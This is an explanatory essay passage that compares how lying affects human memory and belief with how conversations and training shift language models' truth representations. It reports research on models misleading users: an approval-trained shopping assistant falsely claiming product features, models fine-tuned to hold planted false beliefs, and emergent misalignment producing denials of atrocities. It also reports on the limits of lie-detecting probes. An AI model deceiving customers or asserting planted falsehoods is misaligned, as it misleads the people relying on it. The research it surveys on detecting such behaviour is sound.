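Another explanation is that deniers briefly suppress the memory while they speak. In experiments that involve no lying, people learn pairs of unrelated words, such as "ordeal" and "roach", then see "ordeal" again and have to keep "roach" out of mind. They later recall the suppressed words less well than words they never practised. Suppression might also explain why, in one experiment, people who denied seeing words such as "tears", "sorrow" and "grief" were less likely to falsely remember a related word, "cry", that had not been on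 the list. But people who denied details of a filmed car crash were more likely, a week later, to accept false information about their interview, probably because they remembered it too poorly to notice the errors.

### Pretending to have forgotten

About 30% of people who commit violent crimes say they can't remember them, and some are pretending. Christianson and Bylin (1999) had participants read about a crime and imagine that they had committed it. Some then pretended to have forgotten it, while others reported it truthfully. When everyone answered honestly a week later, the pretenders remembered fewer details. Other researchers have found the same result with different materials.

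The pretenders may have remembered less because the others had already practised recalling the crime. To check this, some researchers added people who took only the final test. Otgaar and colleagues report that these people remembered about as much as the pretenders, so the pretence itself probably did no harm. In *Investigating how adopting different deceptive strategies simultaneously affects memory* (2025), liars who combined several kinds of lie recalled fewer correct details and more false ones than people who told the truth, but people who took only the final test did worse still. Lying therefore seems worse for memory than telling the truth but no worse than saying nothing, and perhaps better, since liars still have to think about what they are hiding.

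Some pretenders also add details, for example by claiming to have been somewhere else. Otgaar and colleagues report that pretenders who only left things out later remembered the least, while those who also made things up reported the most false details. But the pretenders chose their own approach, so those who left things out may have remembered the crime less well to begin with. Pretending did not make people more likely to accept false information from others.

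### Making up an event

The best-known experiments on made-up details use forced confabulation, in which interviewers insist on an answer to every question. Ackil and Zaragoza (1998) showed children and adults a nine-minute clip from the film *Looking for Miracles*, then asked about things that were and weren't in it. An interviewer might ask what a thief stole when nobody had stolen anything. One group had to guess if they didn't know, and the other could answer only when sure. A week later, the people who had to guess claimed to have seen some of the details they had made up in the film.

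Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) had people make up whole events, including people and places that were not in the film they had watched. Few believed in these events after one week, but after eight weeks participants claimed to have seen them nearly half the time. This fits the source-monitoring theory, since people may forget inventing a scene before they forget the scene. But the researchers used a recognition test at one week and a recall test at eight, so some of the increase may come from the change of test.

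Listeners' reactions can also affect whether people come to remember what they made up as real. In the two experiments in *Interviewing Witnesses*, the interviewer told adults that some of their invented answers were correct, and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." Participants had known they were making the answers up, but a week later they falsely remembered some of them as real, more often those the interviewer had confirmed. A colleague who says she remembers Mrs Keller might have the same effect on the person who invented her, but a customer who nods at the story may not, because he can't know whether it is true.

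These participants were not really lying, because they had been told to guess. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (2023), a meta-analysis, found that people had more false memories of details they invented voluntarily than of details they had to invent. This might suggest that liars, who usually choose to lie, are at greater risk. However, people who volunteer an answer may already half believe it, unlike a salesperson inventing a customer. According to the meta-analysis, the questions themselves may also mislead people, because asking what the thief stole implies that there was a theft. This may not apply to liars, who usually invent the false premise themselves.

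Inventing a story can also make people forget what really happened. In one experiment that Otgaar and colleagues describe, people who made up a false alibi later had false memories and left out more of what had happened. They had been going over the invented events instead of the real ones.

### Lying about one's childhood

In *Fabrication deflation?* (2004), the psychologist Danielle Polage asked participants to rate how likely it was that various events had happened to them in childhood, and then to try to convince a researcher that an unlikely one had happened. Most people rated the event as less likely after lying about it, but between 10% and 16% became fully convinced that it had happened.

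Most people may have become more certain of the truth because they remembered the effort of lying. But the lie also gave them a reason to search their memories. Someone who has to say that she once got stuck in a tree may think hard about her childhood, remember nothing like it and feel surer that it never happened. Someone else may remember that she really did get stuck in a tree. Polage considered this second possibility, and if it is right, some of the minority had not come to believe anything false.

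Polage's later studies found that belief rose on average. In *Fabrication inflation increases as source monitoring ability decreases* (Polage, 2012), it rose more for events people had lied about than for events they had not, especially when they made up the lie in a separate session from the final rating. People who lied often, or who felt uncomfortable lying, were more likely to come to believe their lies. Discomfort would fit cognitive dissonance, and frequent lying would fit the example of the salesperson who invents half their stories. But people were not randomly assigned to lie often or to feel uncomfortable, and those who easily confuse imagination with memory may lie more often without noticing.

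Polage (2017), in *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, tried to separate the effects of making up a lie and telling it. For each of 45 students, she chose four events that the student thought had probably not happened to them, mostly rated about 2 on a scale from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). Students wrote detailed stories about two of the events. In an interview, they told one of those stories and also a story about a third event, which they had not prepared. Two weeks later they rated the events again.

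| What the student did with the event | Average change in belief |
|---|---|
| Wrote a story and told it | +1.51 |
| Told a story without preparing it | +1.02 |
| Wrote a story but never told it | +0.80 |
| Neither | +0.44 |

Belief rose even for events the students had done nothing with, probably because Polage had picked events with low ratings, which have more room to rise than to fall. Averaged over pairs of rows, belief rose by 1.27 points for told events and 0.62 for untold ones. If telling made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 3 times in 100. Polage concluded that telling a lie, and not just creating one, makes people believe it more.

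That conclusion seems too strong. Students who told an unprepared lie also had to make it up, whereas half of the untold events had no story at all. A fairer comparison is between stories that students only told and stories they only wrote, where the gap is 0.22 points on a scale where individual changes varied by more than 2. The clearest difference is between stories that students both wrote and told and stories they only wrote, but it could come from telling a listener or from going through the story twice. Even the events students had both written and told a story about ended, on average, at only about 3.5 out of 8, still on the "did not happen" side.

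In *Adopting a fictitious autobiography* (2020), Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues tested a much more intensive lie. Of 79 participants, 40 took on the life of Robin Miller, a business student who dreams of opening a bakery in Paris. They practised acting techniques every day for a week, kept a journal, and later tried to convince an interviewer that they were Robin. The other 39 wrote and talked about their own childhoods. Everyone repeatedly rated three events from Robin's childhood, such as getting stuck in a tree.

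The liars' average on Polage's scale, which runs the opposite way to the one they used, rose from 3.3 at the start to 5.4 after the interview, when they had to answer as Robin. As soon as they answered as themselves, it fell to 3.2, compared with 3.4 in the other group. A year later, both groups averaged about 3.4 among the 40 people who replied. Only one liar had gone from thinking the events had not happened to thinking they had, compared with two people who had not lied.

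Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that such an elaborate pretence leaves a clear memory of pretending. That is plausible, but participants had to lie explicitly about only one of the three events, which could have weakened any effect. With 79 people, the study also had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as the biggest in Polage's 2017 experiment. It is better evidence that playing a part rarely confuses people about their own past than that lying never changes belief.

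### Repeating one's own lie

People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The salesperson has heard "90 of every 100" more often than any of her customers because she has said it to all of them. But she knows why it is familiar, whereas a customer who has seen a claim in several advertisements may not remember where he saw it. Repetition should therefore affect her belief mainly once she has forgotten where the figure came from.

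Repeating a lie might also make the truth harder to recall. When people learn a list of fruits and drinks and then practise recalling only "apple", they later have more trouble recalling "pear" than drinks they never practised. Similarly, each time the salesperson answers a question about reliability with 90, she may make 60 a little harder to retrieve. This is an extrapolation, because people in those experiments practised words they had really seen.

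Direct evidence on repeated lies is mixed. Polage (2018), in *Liar, liar*, had people lie or tell the truth about childhood events in two sessions. Those who consistently claimed that an event had happened came to believe in it more, and those who consistently denied a real event came to believe in it less. False claims from the first session gained more belief than those from the second, which may mean that time matters as well as repetition. However, the people who played Robin Miller practised for a week and did not come to believe any of it.

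Riesthuis and colleagues mention Joseph Hirt, an American who for many years told audiences that he had escaped from Auschwitz. In 2016, after a history teacher exposed him, he admitted that he had lied. He could still recognise the story as false after years of repeating it, though he admitted this only after being shown the evidence.

### Forgetting the lie without believing it

A liar can forget that she lied and still know the truth, as people do after denials. She can also remember an invented event while knowing that it never happened. Believing that an event happened is different from recollecting it, which means re-experiencing it with images and other detail. People believe that they were born, for example, without recollecting it. In one experiment, researchers convinced some adults and children that they had once ridden in a hot-air balloon. After the researchers admitted the trick,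 13% of the adults and 15% of the children still remembered the ride but no longer believed that it had happened. The salesperson might likewise picture Mrs Keller's kitchen clearly while knowing that she invented it.

Studies disagree about whether a liar's own denials weaken memory or belief. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* reports that when people denied details themselves, their memory suffered, whereas when an experimenter told them that the details had not occurred, they mainly lost belief in them. But Polage found in 2018 that people's own false denials lowered their belief, by more than false claims raised it. Her participants denied childhood events, which most people remember dimly, while the earlier experiments used pictures and videos that people had just seen. If that explains the difference, denial is more likely to make a salesperson doubt a complaint she half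 remembers from three years ago than a figure she read in a log this morning.

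## Language models in conversation: when earlier text changes what is represented as true

A language model's earlier words stay in its input for the rest of the conversation, up to a length limit, whereas a liar may forget what she said. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that 90 of every 100 machines go a year without a repair, that sentence is part of the input when he asks whether to buy the extended warranty.

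A model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change while people talk to it. A new conversation begins with the same weights and none of the old text. So within a conversation, an earlier claim can affect later answers only through the text.

Researchers can also write the chatbot's side of the conversation themselves, and the program processes those words just as it would its own. They can therefore run a more thorough version of the choice blindness experiments by giving a model a whole conversation that it never had.

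### What a truth probe measures

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, often thousands long, for every word. These lists are the model's internal representations. To build a truth probe, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record the representations, and fit a formula that multiplies each number by a factor and adds up the results. If the total is high, the probe classifies the statement as true.

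*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) traces the method to 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell showed that a model's internal representations can predict whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark then found that a simple probe trained on one kind of fact sometimes works on others. More recent work suggests that models have a range of truth markers, some general and some specific to a subject, rather than a single one.

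Language models trained to predict text may represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model predicts better if it represents what kind of text it is processing. If that is right, a probe for truth may partly measure what a speaker in that kind of text would assert.

A model's answers can differ from what a probe finds, and some researchers concluded from this that models lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) questioned that description and identified three kinds of disagreement between answers and probes.

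Researchers also use "belief" in more than one sense. Most work with probes tries to measure what a model holds true. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from having an internal state that guides behaviour. The researchers gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly the models represented the true and false answers while reasoning. By strengthening either answer's representation, they could steer the final answer in 67% to 85% of cases.

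Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied models' answers without examining their internals. For each of 500 cases, they asked models 16 differently worded questions, such as whether a patient had kidney disease and whether to test for it. They then checked whether a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones.

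Neither result shows that a model is convinced of anything in the way a person is, but they do give "convinced" a testable meaning, which is a state that accounts for many different answers. A probe alone is weaker evidence because, like the skin responses in Gur and Sackeim's voice experiments, the difference it detects may not be the one researchers are looking for.

### Conversations that reversed the probe

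In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a truth probe gives stable results as a conversation goes on, mainly using the model Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and presented each one once with "Yes" added and once with "No" added. The probe scored the model's representation of the added word, so it rated both answers, whichever one the model would have given.

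They summarised the scores in a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

Suppose that the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 for the question about sound, a difference of 5. Asked whether the Earth is larger than the sun, it gives "No" 2 and "Yes" −1, a difference of 3. The margin is 8. If the scores later change to −1 for "No" and 2 for "Yes" on sound, and to 0 and 1 on the Earth, the differences are −3 and −1 and the margin is −4. A negative margin means that the probe now rates the false answers as the factual ones. (These scores are invented.)

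In a warm-up test, the researchers put a short script before the questions. In it, a user announced opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the model's scripted replies gave false answers to two sample questions. With the script, the margin on new science questions became negative, and the model answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly, compared with 99.0% without it. The model was following an instruction, so the probe had probably been tracking which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both with and without the script, so that it had to rely on something that stayed the same when the answers reversed.

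They then used two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model's turns described the spiritual power of chakras and ended with the model calling itself a god. The table gives the percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
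|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model itself | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

The new probe gave similar results. Its margin for general facts stayed roughly the same through both conversations, while its margin for the topic of the conversation became negative. The chakras result is more convincing than the consciousness result, because the "correct" answers about consciousness assume that the model isn't conscious, which some philosophers would question.

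Another model or a person had written most of these texts, and Lampinen and colleagues replayed them to Gemma. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could, the representations changed in much the same way. The representations changed somewhat less in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma than in the largest one, and hardly changed in the 4-billion-weight version, perhaps because that version makes less use of earlier text.

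### A role or a change of mind

Cognitive dissonance is a poor explanation for these results because it concerns a person's own words, and Gemma's representations reversed after conversations it had not generated. In another test, the researchers replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, and the representations switched back and forth with each change of speaker. A person who had changed her opinion to relieve discomfort would not change it back whenever the other side spoke.

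Science fiction stories that the model's side told at a user's request had a much weaker effect. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the probe's margin hardly changed. After a story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious, it changed more, but still far less than after the conversations. Authorship can't explain the difference, because the false claims were in the model's own turns in both the stories and the conversations. The two differed in whether the model's side was speaking for itself or telling a story.

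Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the results fit role-playing better than a change of belief. The closest human parallel is the Robin Miller experiment, where people's ratings went back to normal as soon as they answered as themselves. Gemma's margin also moved a long way back toward the truth, though not all the way, when the researchers added an exchange in which the user asked for a review of the chakras conversation and the model's side criticised its own answers.

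Bem's observers, who inferred a student's opinion from his words, are another possible parallel. To predict text, a language model has to infer what sort of speaker is talking, and a speaker who has called himself a god will probably also say that chakras are real.

It is less clear whether the true answer disappears from the model's representations while the model plays the role. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar reversal in trials where models dealt with either an ally or a rival. In the models' later layers, a probe trained only on the ally trials ranked true and false the wrong way round on the rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds usually ranked them perfectly, so the information was still there, but the first probe's method of reading it worked only on the ally trials.

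Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on opposite day but not on the long conversations, so a better probe might have found the truth about chakras too. They also altered Gemma's representations in a direction that made it answer "yes" more often without a prior conversation, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. The direction's meaning seems to have changed, which makes a negative margin harder to interpret as a false belief. The consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal.

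Probes can also fail in a simpler way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that researchers trained several earlier lie-detecting probes on examples where the instructions alone revealed which answers were false. Such a probe could do well by detecting the role the model had been told to play instead of lies.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they used few conversations and can't show that the representations caused the model's answers, because their probe scored an answer already in the text.

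### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, reported giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an induced compliance task and claimed that it matters whether a model writes something by choice. One coauthor was Eddie Harmon-Jones, a critic of the 39-laboratory replication. In later tests by another group, however, it hardly mattered who had written the model's words.

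In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated subject. After each essay, it was told to ignore what it had written and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. Compared with writing the unrelated essay, writing a favourable one raised the ratings by *d* = 2.16 and writing an unfavourable one lowered them by *d* = 1.80.

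The second study, with 900 runs, varied whether the model was given a choice. In some runs, Lehr and colleagues told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful. In others, they simply demanded an essay. The effect of a favourable essay was *d* = 2.75 with the choice and 2.01 without it, and the effect of an unfavourable essay was 1.83 with it and 1.37 without. To check whether the model had just written better essays when it had a choice, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays. Adjusting for those ratings didn't noticeably reduce the effect.

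It is misleading to compare these effects with the much smaller ones found in people. The standard deviation in *d* here measures how much one model's answers vary from run to run, while in human experiments it measures how much people differ from one another. Runs of one model probably vary much less than people do, so the same shift in opinion yields a larger *d*.

Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the shift could be a "context window effect", in which favourable text makes further favourable text more likely. They argue that such an effect should not depend on choice, and so infer that GPT-4o has developed something that functions like a human self. But choice should affect the output of a program that predicts text well, because someone who freely volunteers to praise a politician is more likely to admire him than someone under orders. GPT-4o's training text also probably included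 many descriptions of dissonance experiments, in which free choice is supposed to matter. This would explain why the program shows an effect of choice that the large replication failed to find in people.

Cummins and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that small features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways without any self being involved. They also reported that GPT-4o's ratings followed the slant of an essay regardless of who had written it. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues said that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Gemma's response to replayed conversations supports the critics' finding about authorship, although Gemma is a different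 model and the experiment did not vary choice.

### Other people's arguments

If authorship matters little, a model's answers should also change after it reads someone else's arguments. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a task, and then asked again. In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or a question about safety, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures, or did its own research on them, before answering questions about policies such as gun control.

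OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% after another model tried to persuade it with information. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases, respectively. Reading had a smaller effect, changing at most 27.2% of answers (for xAI's Grok 4), and research changed at most 10.8%. The lowest figure, 1.7% for GPT-5 after research, may be only ordinary variation between runs.

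A model might state a new position only to agree with whoever it is talking to, since developers train chatbots partly on human ratings and people tend to reward agreement. This would resemble audience tuning more than a change of belief. To test more than stated opinions, Geng and colleagues also gave models tasks in which each option implied a view, such as picking a restaurant for someone when one choice is vegan. After a debate, GPT-5's choices changed in about 41% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 40%. Claude's choices changed more often than its stated views. In the persuasion tasks they tracked round by round, stated views shifted early, while choices kept changing as the conversation got longer.

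These results suggest that the change affects more than politeness, but Geng and colleagues did not examine internal representations or ask the models to deceive anyone. Arguing for a position doesn't seem to have been necessary either, because models that mostly listened changed about as much as models that debated, and GPT-5 changed more.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

A model sometimes responds differently to words it did not produce than to its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this at Anthropic on the company's own Claude models. Each model received a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but the researchers replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically answered that it was an accident.

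The researchers then repeated the test but added the pattern of numbers associated with "bread" to the model's representations of the earlier sentence. The model then often said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern later, while the model processed the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. So the model seems to compare the reply with its own earlier processing, a rough counterpart of source monitoring in people. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

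In a related experiment, Lindsey added patterns to a model's representations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with large open-source models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). The models could detect that something was wrong, but often couldn't identify what the researchers had added, and named common, concrete things instead.

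Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to the Swedish choice blindness experiments in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual answer and whether it identified the text as someone else's when asked.

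Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in only 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was, though it never disowned text it had produced. With more informative prompts, it detected up to 95% of the changes to its reasoning. It also returned to its usual answer in nearly half of the cases where the researchers had altered its reasoning, often while still accepting the text as its own. When the false answer was in an earlier turn, this happened in 28% of all cases. In contrast, most of the Swedes who accepted an altered answer still stood by it minutes later.

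This seems to conflict with the results from Gemma, but Wang and colleagues inserted a single short passage, while Lampinen and colleagues replayed whole conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 is also a newer and more capable model, and Anthropic trains its models to resist users who attribute to them things they did not say. Wang and colleagues measured only the model's answers, so their results don't show whether its representations also stay the same when its answers do.

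### How long the change lasts

A conversation about chakras doesn't change a model's weights, so the next user gets the original answers. If "the model" means the weights, its beliefs haven't changed. But Smolin and Wilder found that the degree of belief they inferred shifted while a single copy of a model reasoned about a case. They suggest that for some purposes it makes sense to attribute a belief to that copy together with its text so far. On this view, Gemma might count as believing in chakras by the end of that conversation, though only within it.

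Others would attribute the belief to the character the model is playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it. A model that returns to its old answers after one critical exchange looks more like one that was merely playing a role.

Some chatbots keep notes from one conversation to the next, so a false claim can outlast the conversation in which it was made. A sales chatbot might invent the figure that 90 of every 100 machines need no repair and write it down. In a later conversation, it would find the figure in its notes with no record that it was made up, much like the official with the forged diary. Someone could still correct the notes, but a false claim that reached the model's weights through further training could affect every later conversation.

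## Training on a model's own outputs: changed speech or changed belief

Developers train a chatbot partly on its own answers, using a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask the model the same question many times and collect the replies, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. People, or a second model trained to predict people's ratings, score the replies. The developers then adjust the weights so that the model produces more replies like the high-scoring ones, and repeat the process with the adjusted model.

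In an invented example, the shop's chatbot gives the true figure of 60 in 80% of its replies and claims 90 in the other 20%. Customers prefer the higher figure, and each round of training doubles the odds that the chatbot will give it. The odds start at 1 to 4 and reach 8 to 1 after five rounds, so the chatbot then claims 90 in 89% of its replies. The scores depend only on the words, so this training would reward a chatbot that came to represent 90 as true exactly as much as one that still represented 60 as true but said 90.

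If training changes only the chatbot's speech, it should still use 60 when the shop asks how many spare pumps to order, but if training also changes its representation of the facts, it should use 90. Training might also rearrange the internal representations so much that a truth probe built beforehand no longer measures truth, in which case a changed reading would not be evidence of either outcome. If developers also marked down replies that a probe flagged as lies, they might favour models that represent the false claim as true, much as Trivers thought that people's ability to catch liars favours self-deceivers.

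### Training for approval

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared shopping assistants before and after training for customer satisfaction. Each customer wanted a particular feature but could see only the products' prices, while the assistant could also see a table of features. The researchers varied whether the table listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent, or left it blank.

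Before training, an assistant built on Meta's Llama 3 claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where the table listed it as absent. After training, it did so in 67.9%. When the entry was blank, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. More than 80% of the trained assistant's replies earned a perfect satisfaction rating.

To find out whether the assistant's beliefs had changed along with its claims, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth:

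index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. An index near 0 means that the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are unrelated. A systematic liar also scores near 0, because her claims are reliably the opposite of her beliefs, but her *r* is negative.

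Suppose a chatbot assigns four machines probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being quiet, and tells customers that only the first two are quiet. Then *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If training makes it call the third machine quiet too but leaves its probabilities unchanged, *r* falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35. If training also raises its probability for the third machine from 0.2 to 0.8, the index returns to 0.01. A chatbot that had come to believe its own sales claims would therefore score about as low as an honest one.

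In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.36. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. This resembles the finding that speakers who tailor a message to earn a reward from their audience still remember the facts accurately.

But the evidence for intact beliefs is limited. The multiple-choice answers, like the sales talk, are outputs of the trained model, and training on customer conversations may have had little effect on how it answers such questions. The assistant also had the table in its input whenever it replied. An experiment in which it had to rely on what it had learned in training would be a stricter test of whether sales talk changes belief.

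Training also made the assistant more likely to mislead customers with literally true statements. The researchers estimated that this practice harmed customers' decisions nearly twice as much after training as before. People who build a case from selected facts are most likely to persuade themselves, but the higher index suggests that the assistant hadn't persuaded itself.

### How deep a planted belief goes

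To know whether training has changed a model's belief, researchers need to know what a changed belief looks like. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They tried describing the claim in the prompt, editing the weights associated with a particular fact, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 documents in which the claim was true, including news articles and textbook passages, all written by another language model.

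They then checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In another test, they told the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and instructed it to answer according to what it actually believed. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

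Editing the model's weights to plant a claim mostly failed. Describing the claim in the prompt worked well in the practical tasks, but the model often dropped it when challenged. After fine-tuning on documents, the model usually kept the claim and sometimes tried to convince its opponent. In a separate test, giving a model trained to reason at length more time to think hardly weakened the planted claims.

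Models were least consistent in treating the most absurd claims as true. The model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to find the errors in a text. Kunda describes a similar limit on motivated reasoning in people, who reach the conclusions they want only as far as the evidence allows. The model's limit seems to come from everything else it has learned about physics.

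An ordinary truth probe rated most of the planted claims as true, both when they were only in the prompt and after fine-tuning. So a probe reading alone can't show whether the model will abandon a claim under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents about facts that also appear in its prompt. This works better than prompting alone, but the model still abandons the facts when someone disputes them over several turns.

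Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and looked for any consistent difference between true and false statements, including the planted ones. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

However, the probe's ability to tell planted facts apart doesn't show that the model disbelieves them. The documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe partly relied on this difference.

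These tests show that training can change more than what a model says. But the model resembles someone who has read thousands of false articles rather than someone who has told a lie, so its closest human counterpart is the salesperson's customer.

### Darwin, Lovelace and bad medical advice

Sturgeon, Africa and Black used similar tests in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* to compare several ways of training a model to make false claims. They wrote profiles of ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five character types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a substance called the aether transmits light. They also collected false statements that the character would have rejected.

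They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and trained copies of it in three ways:

- **Role-play.** They fine-tuned the model on 300 questions with answers in character.
- **Character training.** They wrote a short description of each character's outlook and voice. They then trained the model to prefer answers that followed it over its own out-of-character answers, and fine-tuned it on self-descriptions in character.
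- **Broad misbehaviour.** They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Earlier research had shown that narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. About 6% of this model's answers to open-ended questions were harmful or hostile, compared with none before training.

For each copy, they built a new truth probe and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They measured how far training had moved the relevant false claims toward 1. They also put a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, then either replied that many experts disagreed or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

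| Training | False claims tested with the probe | Shift toward "true" | Stood by a false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The character would have believed them | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | The character would have believed them | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Broad misbehaviour | Denials of atrocities and praise for those responsible | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

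Role-play training changed the model's speech but not much else. The model gave its name and occupation in character almost every time, but it usually took back the false claim when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. The closest human parallel is again the Robin Miller experiment.

Character training is harder to classify. The character-trained model stood by its claims at least as often as the misbehaving model did, but its probe readings moved less. That gap may be smaller than the table suggests, because the figure of 0.12 comes from a middle layer. At the later layer the researchers used for the misbehaving model, the figure was 0.20.

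The misbehaving model was trained on text about medicine, but the claims that shifted most were about historical atrocities. It hadn't come to believe something it kept saying, as a human liar might. The researchers suggest that the training changed the model's general outlook, whereas role-play only selected a character the model could already imitate.

The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the difference. A Llama model trained to speak as Ada Lovelace, with the same number of examples and the same settings as the misbehaving model, stood by its false claims 3.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the misbehaving one.

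But the behavioural tests measure stubbornness as well as belief, and the misbehaving model also stood by simple factual errors at high rates. It defended false claims (56%) more often than true statements it had made (35%), while the original model did the reverse. This difference is better evidence of a change specific to false claims than the 56% alone, though it doesn't explain why the model became more stubborn about everything.

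### When the probe stops working

Two truth probes use the same markers of truth if their lists of factors point in the same direction. Researchers measure this with the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between the probes built before and after training was about 0.58 (roughly 55 degrees) for the misbehaving model and about 0.97 (14 degrees) for role-play, although the role-play comparison used an earlier layer.

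The change of direction could have produced the misbehaving model's result if the new probe measured something other than truth. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore also scored the model's representations with the old probe and scale. The denials of atrocities had moved by 0.29 on the new probe and 0.48 on the old one, so the model's representations do seem to have moved toward what had previously marked statements as true.

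The result for character training is less clear. The cosine between the old and new probe directions was only 0.40, so the probe had turned further than in the misbehaving model. With the old probe, the shift at the later layer was 0.04 instead of 0.20, but it was 0.39 when the researchers kept the old direction and reset the scale using the trained model. They argue that the scale caused the low figure. That may be right, but an estimate that ranges from 0.04 to 0.39 depending on the method is weak evidence of how much a belief has changed. The probe also turned most in the model with the smaller shift, so the amount a probe turns doesn't measure a change of belief.

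Still, among the role-play models, probe scores correlated modestly (0.21) with whether a statement survived a challenge. A statement scoring one standard deviation below average had about a 7% chance of surviving, compared with about 27% for one scoring one standard deviation above average.

Much of the training text also came from other models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the role-play answers, and DeepSeek v4 wrote the answers that character training taught the model to prefer. The results therefore show what can happen when a model learns lines that another model wrote. The shopping assistant is a better example of learning from customer satisfaction scores, and the evidence there suggests that training changed its speech rather than its beliefs.

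### Reasons for an answer already chosen

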